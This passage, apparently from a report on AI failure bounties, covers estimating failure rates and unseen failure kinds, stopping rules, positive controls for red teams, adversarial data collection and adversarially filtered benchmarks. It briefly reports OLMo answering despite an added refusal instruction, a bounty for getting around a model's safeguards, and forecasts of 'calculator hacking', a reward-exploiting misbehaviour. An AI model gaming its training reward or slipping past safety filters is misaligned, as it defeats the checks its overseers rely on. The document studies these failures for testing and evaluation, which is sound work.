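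It was also unclear which part of the system had failed. While reading reports, the judges discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the reply, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Many of the reports therefore described a fault in the connection. A finder outside the company usually can't see such details, and even an accurate description of the failing inputs may send engineers to the wrong component.

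The clearest change to the documentation came after a policy researcher noticed that a claim to support all common uses would include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The organisers amended the documentation to say that the model was not meant for legal advice. They argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to rely on OLMo in court, as lawyers had already done with other chatbots.

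That may be true of people who read the documentation, but the model gave the same bad advice afterwards. Judging a model by its stated purpose lets a company respond to a flaw by narrowing the purpose, which is cheaper than fixing the model. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes research that raises a similar concern, that companies running their own bias bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results. The OLMo organisers suggest that a company should consider prohibiting any use for which it can't judge reports, and should train the model to refuse such requests. Users who never read the documentation would at least see the refusal.

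## Estimating what the search has missed

Once validators have confirmed the reports and a developer has described the patterns in them, the organiser will want to know how often the model fails in use and how many kinds of failure nobody has found. The yield per submission isn't a reliable estimate of either, because finders choose where to look. It also depends on how skilled and careful they are, so a model that hardly ever fails its users can have a higher yield than one that often does.

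Inputs chosen because they caused failures are also poor predictors of whether a new version is better or worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One of the company's usual tests consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, much like the inputs that finders are paid for. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it 92% of the time.

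### From a yield to a failure rate

Finders' reports can still lead to a failure rate if the organiser uses them only to decide what to measure. In an invented example, finders send a health chatbot 200 requests for a child's dose of some medicine, and validators confirm 90 wrong answers, a yield of 45% per submission. The company then does three things:

1. It defines the kind of input as "a request for the dose of a named medicine for a child under 12".
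2. It draws 40,000 requests at random from real traffic and finds that 320 of them, or 0.8%, fit the definition.
3. It has validators judge the chatbot's replies to those 320 requests. They find 28 wrong doses, or 8.75%.

The rate is 0.8% × 8.75% = 0.07%, or 70 wrong doses per 100,000 requests, with a 95% interval from about 45 to 100. Using the finders' 45% instead of 8.75% would have given 360, about five times too many, perhaps because the finders had picked obscure medicines.

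Validators judge only 320 replies, but people or software must sort all 40,000 requests. Software that looks for the words "child" and "dose" will miss a parent who asks how much to give a toddler, so the company should also check a sample of the requests the software rejected. If none of the 40,000 fits the definition, such requests probably make up fewer than 8 in 100,000, which limits how often they can cause harm even if the chatbot gets every one wrong.

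OpenAI's simulation applies random sampling to a model that isn't yet in use. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations that people had with an older one, and an automated grader looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting how training rewards a model. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that no rate would change, partly because many rates hardly did.

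Adding up the rates for each known kind of failure gives a total for only those kinds. The true total is higher if there are kinds nobody has found.

### Counting kinds that nobody has reported

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Most of the information comes from the species they have caught only once or twice. If nearly every species has turned up many times, few are probably missing, but if many have turned up just once, others probably haven't turned up at all.

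Suppose validators have confirmed 120 reports and sorted them into 40 kinds of failure. Eighteen kinds appear once, 6 appear twice, and the other 16 account for the remaining 90 reports. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ reports = 18 ÷ 120 = 15%.

We can see why by imagining that one of the 120 reports, picked at random, arrived last. It would have been new only if no other report was of the same kind, which is true of 18 of the 120.

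An estimate that Anne Chao published in 1984 gives a minimum for the number of kinds still unseen:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice) = 18² ÷ (2 × 6) = 27.

If a search of this size would turn up a given kind λ times on average, the chances of seeing it zero, one or two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times, F₀, F₁ and F₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F₁² cannot exceed F₀ × 2F₂, so F₀ is at least F₁² ÷ (2F₂). The two sides are equal if all kinds are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, more than 27 are missing.

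Both figures are rough. The usual approximations give 95% intervals of about 6% to 24% for the chance of a new kind of failure, and about 8 to 87 for the minimum number of unseen kinds. The 15% is the chance per confirmed report. A user's next request is far less likely to reveal a new kind of failure, because most requests don't fail.

The estimates assume that reports are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, and that the organiser records repeats. They also depend on what counts as one kind of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short pieces of text by how many words they shared. Under a strict rule, nearly every piece formed its own group, and the estimated chance of a new group stayed near 100%. Under a looser rule, the same data gave estimated totals of about 191 groups for one task and 550 for another. An organiser who treats each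 medicine as a separate kind of dosing error will similarly estimate far more unseen kinds than one who groups all medicines together. The organiser should define the kinds before counting, because the estimate is meaningless without those definitions.

### How payment distorts the count

Paid finders don't draw failures at random. The table shows what three common habits would do to the example.

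| | Reports | Kinds seen once | Kinds seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Unseen kinds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 120 | 18 | 6 | 15% | 27 |
| Finders send 60 more of the commonest kind | 180 | 18 | 6 | 10% | 27 |
| Finders copy 12 of the kinds seen once | 132 | 6 | 18 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Nobody submits repeats | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% | no value |

Copying makes the search look more complete than it is. In the third row, finders have copied a dozen finds from a published list. The estimated minimum falls from 27 to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

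Paying only the first person to report each failure causes the opposite error. Finders have no reason to submit a failure that someone else has already reported, so every kind appears once and the search looks as if it has barely begun. Chao's formula then divides by zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a related estimate is also undefined when every sample is of a different kind. Bonuses for novelty have a similar effect because they encourage finders to avoid known kinds.

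An organiser who wants a usable estimate could keep the finds private until a round ends and pay a small sum for repeats. Counting finders instead of reports would also help. A kind of failure that only one person found would then count as seen once, however many examples that person sent. This corrects for finders who repeat a trick, but not for finders who share tricks.

### Uses in software testing and on AI systems

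Software testers have used these estimates on a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to see what goes wrong. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a caught insect and each path through the program's code as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. Like a finder, the fuzzer chooses inputs based on what it has already discovered, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on.

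A fuzzer records every input, whereas a bounty usually records only what finders choose to submit. A complete record is useful even when the search finds no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing figure is then an upper limit on the chance that the next generated input will expose an error. For example, if a million inputs have revealed five paths only once each, that chance is at most about 5 in a million, provided an error would count as something new. This limit applies to the fuzzer's next input, and users' inputs may be quite different.

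Applications to AI are recent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how well data covers the situations in which a model will be used, but does not count failures. In both sensor recordings of people's movements and 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of cases belonged to situations with fewer than five examples. The agreement between the two fields is less striking than it sounds, because the share depends on how finely the researchers chose to divide the situations. When they divided another set of recordings into 78 situations instead of 14, by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, the poorly covered share grew.

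*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to stop looking for failures. A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% limit after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to get a misleadingly good result. The paper's method avoids this by imagining a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below some threshold, such as 10%. In a simplified version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the chance is still above 10%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. The developer can therefore check after every session and stop once the gambler reaches that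 amount.

The full method was tested on records of people using AI coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the failures, and software grouped them into 538 kinds. The limit held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of 1,000 trials, against a target of 95%. Establishing that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind took an average of about 3,045 sessions, a modest assurance for so much testing. When a cheap automated grader did most of the labelling, the developer needed only 896 verified labels but had to run 8,943 sessions.

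The method requires sessions drawn at random from real use, or a known relation between the test inputs and real use. For example, a developer who tests medical requests at twice their rate in real use can give each one half the weight. Nobody can calculate such weights for a bounty, because the probability that a finder would choose a given input is unknown. A developer can therefore use the method to decide when to stop testing random sessions, but not to judge whether a bounty has run long enough.

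### When the finds dry up

Most organisers just watch the flow of reports. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied this flow in 35 public bounties for software flaws on HackerOne. Rewarded finds usually peaked within weeks of the launch and then declined roughly as 1 ÷ t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, the hundredth week brings about 16% as many finds as the first, and a bounty that runs ten times as long produces about four times as many finds in total. (A chart in the paper gives the exponent as 0.34, which makes the decline slower.) Some bounties didn't follow this pattern, such as Twitter's, where finds stayed almost constant.

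New people helped more than extra time. Finds grew with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a bounty with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one program. Maillart and colleagues conclude that people bring different skills and ways of thinking, and they advise organisers to recruit newcomers instead of trying to keep those who have done well.

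The advice is sensible, but the figures don't show what an extra recruit would add. The data covers rewards, so people who searched and found nothing presumably don't appear in it. Large, popular products may also have attracted more researchers and contained more flaws.

Finds can decline even when many flaws remain. In the simplest of the paper's models, each new bounty program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program, which suggests that researchers had moved to programs where flaws were easier to find. The paper has no data on the hours people spent searching, so it can't distinguish a program with no flaws left from one that researchers have abandoned. Finds can also rise again when tools improve, as happened at curl.

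### What an unclaimed prize means

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. A company would offer a reward for every flaw and fix each one until the reports stopped. It could then claim that breaking the system costs at least as much as the reward. An unclaimed $5,000 reward would support the claim that no remaining flaw costs less than $5,000 to find. It would not show that there are no flaws, although some companies treat an unclaimed prize as proof that a product is sound.

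People who believe they can find a flaw for less than the reward may still not look for it, although Schechter assumed they would. They may not have heard of the reward, may be busy, or may fear legal trouble. They also risk finding nothing. Suppose an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour expects a 30% chance of finding a flaw in 20 hours. The search would cost $2,000 and earn $1,500 on average from a $5,000 prize, so the expert doesn't try. The prize then remains unclaimed, even though about 30% of such searches would succeed.

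Schechter suggested that buyers avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody reports a flaw. The finder with the lowest costs can't wait too long for a better price, because a rival might report first. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* analyses this arrangement as an auction and describes the result as a relative measure of a product's security. The price at which a flaw sells shows that somebody could find one for about that much. If nobody reports a flaw at a given price, the result is harder to interpret, because the people able to find one may not be taking part.

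The idea suits deliberate attacks better than blind spots. An attacker weighs the cost of finding a flaw against the gain from using it, but a parent who gets the wrong dosage from a chatbot comes across the flaw by accident, at no cost.

An organiser can't learn anything from an unclaimed prize without knowing who tried, how hard they tried and whether they were capable of succeeding. The number of sign-ups isn't enough, since many people may never have started. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that results depend on who does the testing, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they make.

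Organisers can estimate effort from activity logs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a bounty for finding ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic counted the periods in which each participant was active and chose a period length that made the totals match the hours participants reported in a survey. The paper acknowledges that participants may have overstated their hours.

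Skill is harder to measure, but an organiser can plant a fault in a copy of the model and see how many teams find it. Kaur (2026) recommends this test, called a positive control, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and says that laboratories almost never report the result. Suppose 8 of 10 teams find the planted fault, and three similar teams then find nothing in the real model. If the real model had a fault that was equally easy to find, all three would miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If only 2 of the 10 had found the planted fault, three such teams would miss an equivalent one 51% of the time, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence that the model has no such fault.

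Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate attempt. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one search. A second search counts as independent only if someone else starts without knowing what the first person tried.

### When to stop

Many searches stop when the money runs out. That is a legitimate reason to stop, but the organiser can then report only who searched, for how long, and what they found.

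An organiser can instead stop when the next discovery would cost more than it is worth. If each confirmed report costs $40 in pay and checking, and 15% of reports show a new kind of failure, finding each new kind costs about $267. If the share falls to 5%, it costs $800. This rule can justify ending a particular bounty, but not a claim about the model, because new finders or a different payment rate might bring the cost back down.

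The organiser can estimate how often ordinary use would produce a new kind of failure by closing the list of known failures and testing a fresh random sample of real inputs. If 299 inputs produce no new kind of failure, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of current inputs would produce one. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 inputs. The inputs must be independent, since ten variations on one request provide less information than ten separate requests. The organiser must also choose the sample size in advance and test only once. If the true rate is 1%, an organiser who keeps drawing new samples of 299 has a 40% chance of getting one with no new failures within ten tries. An organiser who wants to check results as they come in can use Li and colleagues' method instead.

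Sampling becomes impractical for rare failures. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes almost 300,000 tests without a failure, by Kaur's figures. Even that rate may be too high if the failure could kill someone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their limit doesn't account for severity either, so a new failure could be disastrous even when the chance of finding one is low.

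The organiser can send independent teams to look for a particular kind of harm and stop after enough of them have failed to find it. The number needed depends on how often teams find a fault that the organiser has planted. If each team has an 80% chance of finding it, two teams are enough to bring the chance that they all miss an equally findable fault below 5%. If each has a 20% chance, it takes 14 teams. These numbers apply only to faults about as easy to find as the planted one, so the organiser should plant several, including some that are hard to find.

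## Using the finds to test and retrain models

A company with several thousand confirmed failures can train its model on them or keep them as a test for the next version. It shouldn't use the same examples for both, because a model trained on them will do well on them whether or not it has improved elsewhere.

Training a model on its failures may not improve it. When the Beat the Machine team added the errors people had found to the original training data, the classifier became worse overall. Researchers have since tried the idea on a much larger scale through adversarial data collection. People write or choose examples while a model answers, and the organiser keeps the examples that the model gets wrong.

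### Search, retrain and search again

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, turned this into a loop. Their models read a passage and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round had four steps:

1. A Mechanical Turk worker received a passage and one of the three verdicts, and wrote a statement that deserved that verdict. If the model judged it correctly, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times later.
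2. Two other people checked each statement that had fooled the model, and a third broke any tie.
3. The team trained a new model on the results, including statements that the old model had judged correctly. It set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test.
4. The search restarted against the new model.

In one case, a news story described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the story, but the model answered "neither".

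| Round | Model in the loop | Confirmed errors per statement written | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

The big fall in yield per statement after the first round is weak evidence that retraining helped, because the team also switched to a stronger type of model. The second and third rounds are easier to compare, and between them the yield on Wikipedia passages fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. The overall yield rose slightly, but the third round included new kinds of text, such as fiction and court transcripts.

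Retraining helped on the collected errors. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three rounds' test sets was 33% with ordinary training data, about the same as guessing, and 54% with the adversarial examples added. Its accuracy on two ordinary test sets hardly changed.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran separate searches against three question-answering models. Workers read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. They beat the weakest model 59% of the time and the strongest 44% of the time. A batch of up to five successful questions paid $2 whichever model they faced, so workers looking for the rarer errors earned less, averaging about $10 an hour against the two stronger models and about $13 against the weakest.

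Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe *Dynabench*, a public website that began with four language tasks, for running such loops. They report that an example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to create and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary collections. They acknowledge that costs will probably rise as models become harder to fool, but are betting that each example is worth more.

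They also report that 33% of the examples in Dynabench's inference task were confirmed errors. Nearly all of the task's examples came from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues report a rate of 9.5%. The two teams presumably counted attempts differently, so readers need to know the denominator of either rate before comparing it with another search's.

### One round, with writers assigned at random

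These projects compared adversarial examples with older collections written by separately recruited people. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed that difference in writers by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to write questions meant to fool the model BERT, questions meant to fool the model ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents each time it failed, so they could double their pay.

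The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions from 741 writers. The team then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per passage, and trained several models on each. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer after training on about 11,300 questions.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
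|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Beat the AI, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| DROP (often needs arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

The last three rows come from 12 existing test sets that none of the writers had worked on. RoBERTa did better on 11 of the 12 after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled BERT, although some of the gaps were small. The exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

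The writers' choice of questions helps to explain this. BERT was apparently good at dates, so people paid to fool it asked about them less often. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. A model trained on the second set therefore gets few examples of a kind of question its users will often ask.

The questions in the middle column came from the same writers, but include those BERT answered correctly as well as those it got wrong. RoBERTa did better on all 12 unfamiliar sets when trained on these than when trained only on the ones BERT got wrong. An organiser who plans to retrain a model should therefore keep the failed attempts too, though most bounties never record them.

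Kaushik and colleagues also tried mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones. On test questions like the existing ones, this removed almost all of the harm. RoBERTa scored 41.4% when trained only on the questions that fooled BERT and 72.6% when trained on the mixture, compared with 73.0% when the added questions were ordinary. Mixing helped less reliably on unfamiliar data. The disadvantage shrank from 10 points to 3 on textbook questions but stayed at about 10 on news stories.

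### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that a single round was too short a trial. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), they ran 20 rounds of a task like the one in Adversarial NLI, with three groups of workers. One group wrote statements without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs, and about 7,000 from each passed the checks.

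For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about those paragraphs without trying to fool a model. They removed 21 because too few crowdworkers gave the intended answer.

Ordinary data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds. By the end, training on the third group's data led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. The best model trained on the third group's data was right 84.4% of the time, which implies roughly 79% for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off early, so spending the same money on more ordinary examples would probably not have closed the gap.

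This result is compatible with that of Kaushik and colleagues, for several reasons:

- Kaushik and colleagues ran one round, and ordinary data was also ahead at that stage in the longer study.
- Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed the checks, including those that had not fooled the model. Their starting model had also learned from large ordinary collections. Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results from training on the successes alone.
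- The 26% improvement is for new statements about the same ten paragraphs, each of which had about 700 training examples. Kaushik and colleagues tested on different kinds of text.

When Wallace and colleagues tested their three final models on statements about other texts, all three did about as well as the model they had started from. Together, the studies suggest that a long search with regular retraining improves a model on the material people have searched thoroughly, but may not improve it elsewhere. A company could afford 700 examples for each of a few narrow subjects, such as children's doses of common medicines, but not for everything people might ask a chatbot.

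### How far a repair reaches

A developer who has retrained a model needs to know whether it has learned to handle a kind of input or merely the reported examples. In an invented case, the developer of the classifier that mistakes white dogs for cats adds 500 new photographs of white dogs, along with 40 reported ones, to its training data. The error rates then change as follows:

| Test photographs | Before | After |
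|---|---|---|
| The 40 reported white dogs | 100% | 0% |
| Other white dogs, not used in training | 80% | 15% |
| White cats | 2% | 20% |
| All other pets | 5% | 5% |

The first row could improve even if the classifier had only memorised the pictures. The second row shows that the repair covers most of the blind spot. The third shows a drawback, since the classifier may now be treating white fur as the sign of a dog. If users' photographs include more white cats than white dogs, the repair could cause more errors than it fixes.

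Adversarial NLI offers a rough check on whether repairs carry over to new kinds of failure. BERT was not the model people were trying to fool in the third round, so its scores on that round's test are fairer than RoBERTa's. It scored 28.8% after ordinary training. Adding the 62,000 training examples from the first two rounds raised this only to 33.4%, about the level of guessing, so the earlier failures had done little to prepare BERT for the next ones. Adding the third round's own examples raised the score to 46.1%, though the comparison favours that round because it supplied more training examples, about 100,000, and contained new kinds of text.

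Results were better for hate speech. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote about 40,000 entries over four rounds. Models from the later rounds were harder to trick and did better on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The final model scored 94% on it, according to Kiela and colleagues. About 15,000 of the entries were perturbations, texts that annotators had typically changed just enough to reverse the label. A hateful sentence and a nearly identical harmless one may teach a model what makes the difference, much as white cats would help in the invented case. But the overall result doesn't separate the effect of these pairs from that of the other new entries.

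Finds can also help a model other than the one people were trying to fool. Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on questions collected against the weakest of their three models, then tested it on questions it couldn't answer after ordinary training. It scored 39.9 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers, compared with 41.0 when it was retrained on questions collected against RoBERTa itself. A company that replaces its model therefore has good reason to keep its old finds.

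All these models are small by current standards, and each did one narrow task. Developers train current chatbots on far more data and for many purposes, so fixing one failure could fix more related failures or disrupt more of the model's other abilities. Williams and colleagues' study of the GPT-5 series suggests that a chatbot's good score on old failures is weak evidence that it has been repaired.

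A company can test whether retraining fixes more than the kinds of failure it trained on by sorting its finds into, say, ten kinds and training on nine of them. If the error rate on new examples of the tenth kind also falls, the improvement extends beyond the kinds used in training. Repeating this with a different kind held back each time would show which kinds improve when the model is trained only on the others.

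### Testing with one model's failures

Organisers may also be tempted to compare models on these failures, because accurate models all score highly on ordinary test sets. In a made-up example, three models answer 1,000 questions, and the organiser keeps only the 100 that model A gets wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Errors shared with A | Score on the 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
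| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90% | 60 | 40% |
| C | 80% | 30 | 70% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B looks far better. C makes twice as many errors as either but comes first because most of its errors are on questions the organiser has thrown away. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such tests encourage researchers to build models that are different but not better. They add that the selection can remove whole skills from a test if the first model already has them.

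A company that replaces A with B faces the same problem. If it tested B only on its collection of old failures, it would see that B had fixed 40 of them but miss the 40 new errors B makes on questions A got right.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 language models and four existing tests. For each model in turn, they trained many quick classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. On one test, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before the filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45% on the remaining questions, where guessing would have scored about 33%.

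The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, partly because the scores were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. But a model nearly always fell in the rankings when it had served as the filter, and never rose. The stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

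Their evidence is more limited for questions that people write to fool a live model, which are closer to what a bounty collects. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below that. But only two of the 18 models had been the target when such questions were collected, and stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones.

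### Several models, ordinary questions and new rounds

Kiela and colleagues propose to put several models of different designs in the loop, so that no single model determines which questions are kept. Phang and colleagues agree that this might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but expect the disputed questions to remain. Their share could even rise. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 questions in the example have wrong answer keys, and all three models "fail" them by answering correctly. These 10 would make up 10% of the questions that A fails, but at least a third of the questions that all three models fail, since there are at most 30 of those.

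The second proposal is to report scores on ordinary questions as well, which would expose C immediately. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary test sets than select for failures, but they acknowledge that those sets must become very large. A few thousand questions are enough to reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

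Bowman and Dahl see a use for occasional contests that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. An organiser could give similar finders the same number of hours with each model and compare the confirmed failures. The finders would then search each model for its own weaknesses.

The third proposal is to update the test before it becomes too easy for models. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, gives the example of SWAG, a test that used models to select difficult questions. Most models did poorly on it when it appeared, but BERT soon nearly solved it. *Dynatask* (2022) describes an extension of Dynabench that lets anyone set up a task and revise its test as scores approach the maximum. Kiela and colleagues advise keeping the earlier rounds as well, since writers may concentrate on the newest weakness while retrained models lose abilities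 they used to have. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable, so researchers have to rerun old models on each new set.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) proves that if training on a fixed dataset leaves an error rate of about ε, three rounds of searching and retraining can reduce it to the order of ε². If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%, though the true figure could be several times that. The proof assumes idealised conditions that don't hold when writers avoid dates or reuse favourite tricks. A related result for longer searches guarantees that a model picked at random from many rounds is probably accurate, but doesn't guarantee this for the latest model.

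### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the best-known tests of language models, came from a paid search. The organisers offered experts a share of a $500,000 prize pool for difficult questions with answers that were easy to check. They tried each question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. The resulting set has 2,500 questions, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on AI agents. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a method for scientific reasoning, counts 2,158 text-only questions, about three-quarters of which require a short exact answer.

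The best score on the text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% by September 2026. The first scores were low partly because the organisers had thrown out the questions that models of the time could answer. Part of the early rise may therefore have come from newer models making different mistakes, as B and C do in the example above. That can't explain most of it, because a model will hardly ever guess the right short answer to a specialist question.

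Errors in the answer key, by contrast, lower scores. Like any selection of failures, the filter favours questions with wrong keys, and the people who wrote them can still win prizes if reviewers miss the errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) were likely to be wrong, and a revised version of the paper lists that analysis among its references. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, in which 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible, so a perfect physicist would score only about 84%. The review deliberately chose text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the 99 were not a random sample.

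Other difficult tests have this problem too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found faults in all of them, including wrong solutions, ambiguous questions and marking errors. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set at least once in four attempts. This measure is generous because a user normally asks once and may not be able to tell which of four answers is right.

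Even if its answer key had no errors, the exam would be a poor guide to where a deployed model fails. Mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, and experts wrote the questions to be as hard as possible. A parent might ask a chatbot what dose of a medicine to give a child, which any pharmacist could answer. A model could score 90% on the exam and still get that dose wrong, and the company can't learn from any exam score how many parents will ask.
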